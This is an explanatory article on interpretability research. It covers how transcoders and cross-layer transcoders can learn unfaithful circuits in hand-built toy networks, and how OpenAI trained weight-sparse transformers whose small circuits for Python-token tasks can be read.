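Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so tests on one can show that an attribution graph predicts badly, but not what the graph should have contained. A researcher who writes a small network's weights by hand knows its mechanism and can compare it with what a transcoder learns. In one such network, a transcoder memorised an input that the network processes like any other. In another, a cross-layer transcoder merged two steps of computation into one.

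### A feature for one repeated input

Olah used a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Each output needs two neurons:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

An input of 0.5 activates the first neuron, an input of −0.5 activates the second, and the output is 0.5 in both cases. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learned features that almost exactly matched these neurons.

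Olah then mixed one fixed input into the data, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

p · ReLU(s p·x − b)

where s and b are learned numbers. If s were 1 and b were 2, the activation would be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p this equals 1, so the feature writes out p, which is the right answer. If only one of the three numbers is nonzero, the feature stays off. The ordinary features for these three numbers had also shifted so that they no longer activated on p. Olah calls the new feature a datapoint feature.

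Both mechanisms give the right output on p, so their reconstruction loss on p is the same, but the datapoint feature has a lower sparsity loss. The network's own mechanism uses three active features on p, each with an activation of 1 and a decoder of length 1. With the constant c set to 2 for illustration, their total tanh penalty is 3 × tanh(2) = 2.89. The datapoint feature has a longer decoder, √3 or about 1.73, but tanh has nearly levelled off by then, so its penalty is only tanh(3.46) = 1.00.

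The saving is therefore 1.89 each time p appears. If p is 5% of the data, the average saving is about 0.09 per input, multiplied by the sparsity coefficient. This has to outweigh any errors that the changed features cause on other inputs. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controlled whether datapoint features formed, as this calculation suggests.

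Language models memorise some text, and a datapoint feature would accurately describe how they handle it. The feature is an error here only because the network doesn't treat p specially. In a real model, it is hard to tell whether such a feature is an error, because a passage that is common in the transcoder's training data was probably common in the model's too.

The penalty can also favour narrow features without outright memorisation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that a transcoder could, in the extreme, have a separate feature for every training example. In the small language model they studied, 57% of the features in a PLT with about 4,000 features had more than one close match in a PLT with about 32,000. Much of the larger PLT seems to consist of split versions of features that the smaller one already had.

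### Matching the Jacobian

The datapoint feature gives the right output on p but responds wrongly to a small change in p. If the first number in p falls from 1 to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because the activation in the example above falls to 0.9.

A layer's Jacobian records all such responses. It is a matrix whose entries give the change in each output per unit of change in each input. For the first three numbers at p, the rows are:

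| Output | Network's response to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Datapoint feature's response to x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the table, six entries differ by 1, so this term is 6 even though the outputs agree. Computing whole Jacobians would take a huge amount of computation for a large model. Olah instead multiplies the difference between the Jacobians by a random vector and takes the squared length of the result, which takes little computation with backpropagation. If the vector consists of three random signs, (1, 1, 1) and its negative each give a squared length of 12, and the other six combinations each give 4. The average is 6, the same as the full calculation.

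With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three numbers remained slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could also lower the new term by manipulating its gradients. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it may add little to the sparsity loss while changing the Jacobian a lot. The tanh penalty discourages this more than a penalty proportional to activation would.

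Superposition is a more basic difficulty. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, activating it makes the layer respond weakly to changes in those other concepts. Olah considers these weak responses a by-product that a transcoder shouldn't copy, so matching the layer's Jacobian perfectly isn't the goal. He describes the work as very preliminary, and the experiment shows only that Jacobian matching can fix this kind of error in a toy network.

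On real models, the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs differ greatly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians for a transcoder at layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of the agreement came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the MLP. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Some of this gap may be the blur that Olah expects from superposition, but probably not all of it.

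Larger dictionaries may not help. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders on Anthropic's 18-layer model seemed to match the MLP's Jacobian less well. Part of the mismatch arises because each active feature responds to changes in only one direction, so 50 active features can respond to at most 50 independent directions, even if the MLP responds to more.

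Olah designed his network to make a transcoder fail, so it doesn't show how often transcoders fail. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a more favourable case, a five-layer language model trained on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and only eight active at a time. These neurons are mostly easy to interpret, and a transcoder's features can be checked against them. A transcoder with the same width and sparsity recovered the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder.

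The transcoder was clearly better, but its design was nearly identical to the layer it imitated, so an exact solution was possible. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01. Even a very small error on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has found the right parts.

### Two steps collapsed into one

The Boolean network tests whether a CLT preserves the order of a computation. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons, e to h, which compute the two XORs. The second layer has one neuron, i, which is active only if both XORs are true.

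The table follows one input for which the expression is true, and a second that differs only in d:

| Neuron | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | Same, but d = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| e = ReLU(a − b − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| f = ReLU(b − a − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| g = ReLU(c − d − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| h = ReLU(d − c − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | 1 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each activated when one of the pairs failed, and cancelled the corresponding values.

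A single feature can recognise the first input in the table by computing a − b − c + d. This equals 4 on that input and at most 2 on the other fifteen, so a JumpReLU threshold of 3 separates them. One decoder can then write e = 1 and h = 1 to the first layer's output, and another can write i = 1 to the second layer's output without using e or h to compute it.

An experiment on the network shows that this account is wrong. If we set e to 0 after the first layer, neuron i receives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and switches off. In the CLT, i would stay at 1, because the feature that writes it depends only on the original inputs. A PLT trained on the same network also reproduced every output, but its second-layer feature reads e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

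One feature can reasonably represent several layers when they only strengthen the same signal, but the Boolean network's second layer computes something new from e through h. Breaking the connection between layers distinguishes the two cases, because a signal that the layers only strengthen should largely survive, while a result that depends on an intermediate step should not.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

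A shallow lookup table usually needs more features than a layered computation. An AND of ten XOR pairs is true for 1,024 inputs, but a two-layer network of the same design would need only 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be impractical for more complicated computations in real models. But the sparsity loss depends only on active features, so if the dictionary is large enough, a lookup table with one active feature per input can have a lower sparsity loss than a layered circuit with several.

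The penalty also makes it cheap for an existing feature to write to another layer. It uses the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, so two decoders of length 1 have a combined length of √2, not 2. With an activation of 1 and c set to 1, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| One feature writing to two layers | tanh(√2) = 0.89 |
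| Two features, each writing to one layer | 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 |

Adding a decoder raises the sparsity penalty by 0.13, about a sixth as much as activating another feature. The difference grows with the number of layers. A feature that wrote equally to ten layers would add at most 1 to the penalty, while ten separate features would add about 7.6.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

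If the incentive matters in practice, CLTs should rely on early layers more than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small using 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers of active features across layers.

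The researchers also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B built with an existing CLT and with existing PLTs. The number of prompts is given as 60 in the study's text and 45 in a figure caption. The prompts included memorised passages, hand-written examples and sentences from the internet. For each graph, the researchers added up the positive edge weights layer by layer. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth with the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

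This pattern is consistent with collapsed steps, but a CLT that correctly merged a repeated signal into one early feature would also move weight towards early layers. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders in the Gemma comparison, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

The evidence from a larger model is more mixed. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method activates exactly 360 features per token and lets training determine how to distribute them across layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, more than its low reconstruction error would justify, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both results to early features being able to write to later layers. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the middle of the model, where the MLPs were hardest to reproduce.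 Their limit counts active features and does not directly penalize extra decoders, so early layers could have dominated even more easily than under Anthropic's penalty. They did not, which suggests that the extreme concentration in GPT-2 small is not inevitable.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the features of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more of a feature's output went to later layers, the less the feature resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly represented a computation spread over several layers might not resemble a single neuron either, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

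### Two explanations of the MIT licence

The most concrete example from a language model uses the MIT licence, a standard software licence common in public code. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues drew the circuit with both kinds of transcoder and got different explanations for the prediction.

In the PLT graph, one group of late features promoted forms of "sell", and another promoted present-tense verbs in general. The second group received input from the earlier verbs in the list. The researchers concluded that the model uses general grammar and adds a small memorised correction. The CLT graph had features for "sell" but no counterpart to the present-tense group. Most of its connections came directly from features in the first two layers, and many of those features only identified tokens. This graph therefore suggested that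 the model had simply memorised the sentence.

To check that the present-tense features were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features activated where expected on 11 of the 20 prompts and on none of the controls. Steering two of the features in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". Steering had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, which the model can't have memorised.

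These interventions are good evidence that the original model can use the information in these features, which the CLT graph omits, to choose a verb form. They don't show how much the model normally relies on that information when completing the MIT licence. Nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may really use a lookup table, in which case the PLTs would have invented the intermediate step. This is also a single example, and one reader objected that this CLT may just have missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that their theory predicts such omissions, but that they needed more cases to show a pattern.

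The licence also resembles the repeated input in Olah's experiment. It appears so often in public text that a transcoder could activate fewer features by memorising it, whether or not the model had done so.

### Whether a wrong mechanism matters if the answers are right

Another reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the Boolean CLT on values other than 1 and −1. Suppose d is 0.5 and the other inputs match the first column of the table. The network gives h = 0.5 and i = 0.5. The lookup feature computes a − b − c + d = 3.5, still above its threshold, so its activation falls only from 4 to 3.5 and it writes 0.875 for i. The CLT would be wrong unless other features corrected it. This calculation uses the illustrative feature above, not the weights that Lange and colleagues' CLT learned.

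The researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but said faithfulness means more than that. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. The reader accepted the distinction but still cared only about the predictions.

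The two positions differ less than they seem to for circuit tracing, because researchers also use circuits to predict the effects of interventions. Setting e to 0 makes the Boolean network and its CLT disagree on an input from the training data. Even the two multiplication programs would respond differently if someone changed a number halfway through the calculation.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a large practical effect of this kind in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained transcoders to match the model's final output while replacing all of its MLPs at once. During training, some transcoders received activations from the original model, and others received activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The best PLTs trained on the original model's activations raised its loss by only 0.18 when they still received those activations. When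 transcoders trained this way instead received activations containing one another's errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5.

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for the conditions of their training instead of copying what each MLP does. Standard transcoders, including those behind Anthropic's graphs, learn to match each layer's output directly. This limits that kind of compensation, so the figures don't apply to them.

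### Changing the sparsity penalty

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising change to be penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that two decoders of length 1 would count as 2 instead of √2. They suggest that writing to another layer would then be penalized about as much as activating a separate feature there.

That would be true if the penalty grew in proportion to length, but tanh levels off. In the earlier example, the new rule would give one feature writing to two layers a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96. The second decoder would add 0.20 instead of 0.13, still far less than the 0.76 another feature would add. If tanh were applied to each decoder separately and the results were added, the second decoder would also add 0.76.

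In the only reported attempt, a researcher used summed lengths while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers, but gave no figures. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside tanh harder to choose. The effect may have been weak because tanh levels off, but one informal trial can't settle this.

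Lange and colleagues also propose limiting how far a feature can write, for instance to the next five layers. This would prevent a first-layer feature from bypassing most of a deep model. It would also reduce the number of decoder matrices in an 80-layer model from over 3,000 to about 400. But a feature could still skip steps within its five layers, so the limit would not have prevented the error in the two-layer Boolean network.

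## How OpenAI trained transformers with most weights set to zero

A weight-sparse transformer needs no transcoder, so its circuits can't contain errors introduced by one. In work that came out in November 2025 and later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Gao and colleagues made these circuits small by adding one step to ordinary training. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this method as a very direct way to ensure that parts of a model have few connections and no interference weights, which are the connections found among CLT features that serve no function.

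### Removing weights during training

Gao and colleagues train with AdamW, a standard optimiser that updates each weight using running averages of its past gradients. After every update, they keep the same fraction of weights in each matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix connects four channels of the residual stream to three neurons, and the model may currently keep five of the twelve weights:

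| Neuron | Weights after the AdamW update | Weights after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.9, 0, 0.3, 0 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.7, 0.02, −0.4 | 0, 0.7, 0, −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.25, −0.8, 0.15 | 0, 0, −0.8, 0 |

The cut compares weights across the whole matrix rather than within each neuron, so neuron 3 ends up with only one connection. A removed weight can come back. If the next update moved neuron 1's second weight from 0 to 0.35 and left the others unchanged, the cut would keep that weight and remove the 0.3 instead. The weight has to exceed 0.3 in a single update, because the cut resets it to zero each time it falls short. AdamW keeps tracking the gradients of weights at zero, so a connection that would consistently reduce the loss has the best chance of returning.

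Training starts with every weight allowed to be nonzero. The number allowed then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate includes a factor of 1/√(weight L0), so cutting the number of nonzero weights to a hundredth multiplies this factor by ten. Without this factor, reducing the number gradually had no benefit. The researchers also tried a smoother method that learns whether to switch off each weight under a sparsity penalty, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

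An extra rule leaves every neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights after the cut. Gao and colleagues added it to prevent dead neurons, which never activate, but they found that it made predictions worse, and they may not use it again.

### The model and its training data

The architecture is close to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream with 2,048 channels, and a context length of 256 tokens. As in the small matrix, the limit is on the number of nonzero weights, so the researchers can make a model wider without adding more of them.

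Several design choices make the model's parts easier to interpret. Whenever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes neurons, queries, keys or values, or writes back to the stream, the model keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. Each attention head has only 16 channels, which seemed to give the heads clearer roles, although small heads run less efficiently.

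The models also use RMSNorm to rescale the stream. GPT-2 used LayerNorm, which subtracts the average before rescaling and would turn (0, 0, 3) into a multiple of (−1, −1, 2). RMSNorm only divides by the size of the vector, so a channel at zero stays at zero and can mean that a concept is absent.

One component, a bigram table, stays dense. It adds a score to every possible next token based only on the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4 million entries, but each has a simple meaning.

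The training text is Python code written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that the simple code would let interesting circuits form in small models, but they did not test whether it made a difference. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple code.

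### Twenty choices between two tokens

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. Each task pairs prompts that differ in the detail that decides the answer. Six of them are:

| The model chooses between | The answer depends on |
|---|---|
| a closing single or double quote | the quote that opened the string |
| `]` and `]]` | how deeply the list is nested |
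| `.add` and `+=` | whether a variable is a set or a string |
| `in` and `:` | whether the line starts a `for` or a `while` loop |
| `enumerate` and `range` | whether the loop has two variables or one |
| `'r'` and `'w'` | whether the file's name suggests reading or writing |

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another gives three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges (the nonzero weights that connect them). Each layer's reads and writes are separate nodes, so a circuit can include one layer's use of a channel and leave out another's.

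Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the geometric mean of the number of edges in each task's circuit. If one task needed 10 edges and another 1,000, the geometric mean would be 100, while the ordinary mean of 505 would mostly reflect the harder task.

### Learning which nodes to switch off

The search for a circuit leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a set of switches, one per node. Each node i has a number τᵢ between −1 and 1, and its activation xᵢ becomes

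mᵢ xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) x̄ᵢ, where mᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0 and 0 otherwise

Here x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the training text, so switching a node off replaces its activation with that average (mean ablation). The same switches apply to every prompt and token position.

An on-off switch is hard to train because a small change in τᵢ usually leaves mᵢ unchanged, so the true gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust τᵢ. The researchers therefore use a surrogate gradient. They run the model with hard switches but calculate gradients as if each switch were a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The curve has a slope everywhere and is steepest around zero, where a switch is closest to changing.

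Training minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

The researchers start their search for a good value of c at 0.0001, where keeping a node is worthwhile only if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.0001. After training, they adjust the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a fixed task loss, normally 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer, since e^(−0.15) = 0.86. Guessing evenly between two answers would give a loss of 0.69.

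Two further steps help the circuits reach that target. Pruned models' predictions are often too confident or not confident enough, so the researchers fit a scale and a shift to the final scores, though they admit this correction may not be principled. They also automatically search for good pruning settings, using 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Results were poor at the start of the search but dramatically better by the end. A circuit's measured size therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers search for it, as well as on the model.

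The learned switches found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss. They still kept some nodes that made no real difference, which the researchers removed by hand in the circuits they studied closely. According to a later replication, a method this good at finding small circuits might also find ones that the intact model doesn't use.

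### Circuits a sixteenth of the size

The researchers mainly compared a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, meaning they predict Python code equally well overall. They pruned both models to a range of target losses on each task. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss.

Counting edges favours the sparse model to some extent, because its circuits could have fewer edges without having fewer nodes. Pruning chooses the nodes, and every nonzero weight between them counts as an edge. If a circuit keeps 20 channel reads and 10 neurons, those neurons have 200 incoming edges in a dense model, but only 40 if four-fifths of the weights are zero.

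*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication, avoids this problem by counting nodes. Drori trained four small two-layer models on simple stories, one dense with 1.4 million weights and three sparse with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. On two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one at the same task loss. On a third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models needed fewer, and by a smaller margin. The advantage therefore seems to be real and to extend beyond Python, although its size depends on the task. Drori set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, so the exact reductions aren't comparable.

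Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, fixing only the circuit's nodes at their averages. Although the circuits contain a tiny fraction of all the nodes, the models' loss on the tasks became far worse without them. Removing larger circuits did only slightly more damage than removing small ones. The models evidently had no complete backup for the small circuits.

### Trading capability for smaller circuits

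Reducing the number of nonzero weights (the weight L0) in a model with a fixed total number of weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the weight L0 constant improves this trade-off, making the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

The improvement makes sense if we count connections. A matrix with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and 10,000 nonzero weights averages 10 nonzero weights per row. Doubling its width and height while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowers the average to 5 and gives four times as many places to put each weight. In principle, the larger model loses nothing, because it can copy the smaller one by leaving the new rows and columns empty. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern for sparse activations in their models, where a moderate increase in width made up for extreme sparsity.

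Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction quality and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Training on more text improved predictions but generally led to larger circuits.

Circuit size also doesn't measure how much a node's exact value matters. If the value matters, an explanation has to account for it as well as for when the node is active. Gao and colleagues tested this by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, a low one and a high one, and measuring how well the circuit still worked. The results were noisy, but circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance, the opposite of the trend for circuit size. The sparsest models may encode more information in the strength of each activation.

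### Why sparse models cost more to run

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of the same capability. This is because a sparse model needs far more total weights to match a dense one, and the hardware runs only slightly faster when most of them are zero.

Graphics chips (GPUs) multiply matrices quickly by working in blocks. They copy a block of neighbouring numbers, up to 128 by 256, into fast memory and pass it to Tensor Cores, which are circuits built to multiply matrices. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are spread evenly, a block of the largest size has about 33 nonzero numbers out of 32,768, and the chip moves and multiplies the zeros as well.

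The alternative is to fetch the nonzero weights one by one and use the chip's general-purpose cores. On Nvidia's H100, these perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Skipping 999 of every 1,000 multiplications can more than make up for the slower speed, and the researchers found the general-purpose cores more efficient when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

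Training also includes computation that skipping zeros doesn't remove. Each weight matrix requires three large multiplications: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass gradients back to the layer's input, and one to calculate the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse matrix. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and the algorithm uses its full result to select which zeroed weights become nonzero again. The three take similar amounts of arithmetic, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most about three times faster. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, zero or not, and the early part of training is dense.

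Gao and colleagues think these software problems can be solved, and say they put off solving most of them so they could try ideas quickly. They don't think better chips could close the gap completely, because a chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs extra wiring, which leaves less room for the units.

### The limit of tens of millions of weights

The researchers also report that it is hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in late 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this as an open challenge. A rough calculation suggests how this problem is related to the amount of compute needed. To double the number of nonzero weights without giving each neuron more connections, a model with the same number of layers has to be twice as wide. Its matrices then have four times as many entries, and with software that multiplies the zeros,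 running it takes about four times as much compute. A hundredfold increase in nonzero weights would make the matrices 10,000 times larger. Adding layers instead takes less compute but makes the circuits longer.

Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency of training sparse models by developing more efficient training methods or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

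### Later attempts to reduce the cost

The largest practical speedups have come from regular patterns of zeros. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) made pretraining 1.4 to 1.7 times faster by setting two weights in every group of four to zero, a pattern that recent Nvidia chips support directly. But half the weights remain, and the method returns to dense training towards the end, so it doesn't produce a model with few connections. Gao and colleagues tried the same pattern and got some speedup, mostly less than the theoretical factor of two.

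*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU software that uses scattered zeros to speed up models with billions of parameters, and that greatly reduces the memory needed for intermediate activations. In *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026) point out that most sparse training keeps a full matrix and multiplies it by a mask of ones and zeros, which takes longer than leaving the matrix dense. They store only the nonzero weights instead. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix with 95% zeros and one input at a time, masking took twice as long as ordinary multiplication, and their method took less than a third as long. In training GPT-2 with 99% zeros, their layer reduced peak memory by up to 40% compared with masking and gave equally good predictions.

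The method of Badour and colleagues comes closest to what weight-sparse transformers need, but it doesn't fit the training method of Gao and colleagues as it stands. It saves computation by calculating gradients only for existing connections, so those gradients can't be used to choose which missing connections to restore. Badour and colleagues also designed their own multiplication routine for one or a few inputs at a time. With four inputs, existing sparse routines were already faster on large matrices, and language models usually train on many more inputs at once.

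*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes OpenAI's other route and starts from a trained dense model. It approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and that researchers can switch on and off much like a neuron. Fitting A and B took less than 1% of the data needed to train equally accurate transcoders, and the resulting circuits typically needed fewer edges.

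The method worked on all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small after some further training, and on a single matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. With 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B is much larger than any weight-sparse transformer trained from scratch. But the units still read from and write to the dense model's own channels, each of which may carry several concepts, so a person may not be able to understand a unit even if it has few connections.

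Researchers who train weight-sparse models from scratch have kept them small. Drori's code runs about three times faster than OpenAI's, but the models had at most 1.3 million nonzero weights. Removing weights on an exponential schedule gave them slightly better predictions than a linear one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also keeps only the largest weights, but for its main circuit comparisons it sets just 75% of weights to zero, a level chosen partly to keep the graphs readable.

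## Three circuits read in full

A small circuit can still make no sense to a person, so Gao and colleagues also tried to explain three of their pruned circuits in words. They chose circuits that looked simple, from two models, and one researcher worked on each for about a day. They deleted nodes that made almost no difference but that mask pruning had kept, and tested their description of each node by changing the node's activation. These three circuits are therefore probably easier to read than most of the circuits for the other 17 tasks.

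### Closing a string

The model has to finish code such as `print("hello` with either `")` or `')`. Gao and colleagues used quotation marks next to a parenthesis because `("` and `('` are always single tokens, whereas a bare quotation mark can merge with its neighbours in many ways. The circuit therefore covers only strings that open directly after a parenthesis.

In the embeddings, the token `('` writes to channel 205 of the residual stream, and `("` writes to channel 207. In the first MLP layer, neuron 2790 reads the single-quote channel and neuron 863 reads the double-quote channel. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive after either kind of quote, while channel 460 is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one. Gao and colleagues call these two signals neurons in their text, but their diagram and OpenAI's summary place them one step later,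 in the residual stream.

With invented activations of 1, the signals would be:

| Token | Neuron 863 | Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 (any quote) | Channel 460 (which quote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in layer 10 then uses channel 985 for its keys and channel 460 for its values. Suppose the last token's query is 6, so that the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens has a score of 0. The opening quote gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or 95% of the attention. The head writes 0.95 to channel 83 for a double quote and −0.95 for a single one, which raises the probability of the matching closing token.

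The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Channels 985 and 460 count as two nodes each, because the MLP writes them and the head reads them. The other eight nodes are the MLP's two reads, the two neurons, the head's query, key and value, and its write to channel 83. Two of the edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, two lead into the key and the value, and one leads out of the head.

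The query has no incoming edge because Gao and colleagues treat it as a constant. They checked this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The query is therefore nearly constant, though a small part of its effect depends on the text.

They are confident that this is how the model closes strings in their task. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) built a circuit with a similar outline in a model the size of GPT-2, running from the embedding through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Somani installed a short program in place of ordinary attention, adjusted it, and proved that the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. Because the circuit was built this way, it isn't evidence that unmodified models close strings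 with a similar one.

### The same nodes on ordinary code

A node that tracks quotation marks in the task might do something unrelated elsewhere, so Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on the full range of training text. Some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning. They picked channel 83, where the head writes its result, as a particularly clear example. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings.

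Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that the two neurons also keep their roles on Python code from a public collection. Neuron 863 responds to double quotes and neuron 2790 to single quotes. Several of the neurons' other input weights matter for quotes in different settings, such as dictionary entries and lists, so the circuit for this task is part of a more general quote detector.

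A readable part of a circuit may still need a fairly complicated description. For example, one weight connected with this circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while it is still inside a string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write short rules for when this weight matters, and scored each rule by how well it accounted for the weight's effect, with 1 as a perfect match. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while the best rule that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. The same quotation mark can open or close a string, so a rule has to depend on what came before it.

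### Counting brackets by averaging

The second task is to close a flat list, such as `[5, 3, 11`, with `]`, and a nested list, such as `[[5, 3`, with `]]`. The tokenizer treats `],` as a single token, so a lone `]` is unlikely to close a row in the middle of a nested list. Gao and colleagues studied this task in a second model, which is available for download as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. It has about 0.4 billion weights, most of them zero.

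The circuit first detects opening brackets. The embedding of `[` writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 adds them up in a single value channel. The value is high at every opening bracket.

That head's queries are close to zero and its keys are the same at every position, so it attends equally to every token so far. It averages the bracket signal over those tokens and writes the result to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the nesting depth.

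The model then turns this average into a choice between two answers. A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. The head also has an attention sink, an extra learned score that competes with the tokens for attention but has no value to copy. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When the average is high, attention shifts to the tokens and the head writes a positive number to channel 1079, which promotes `]]`.

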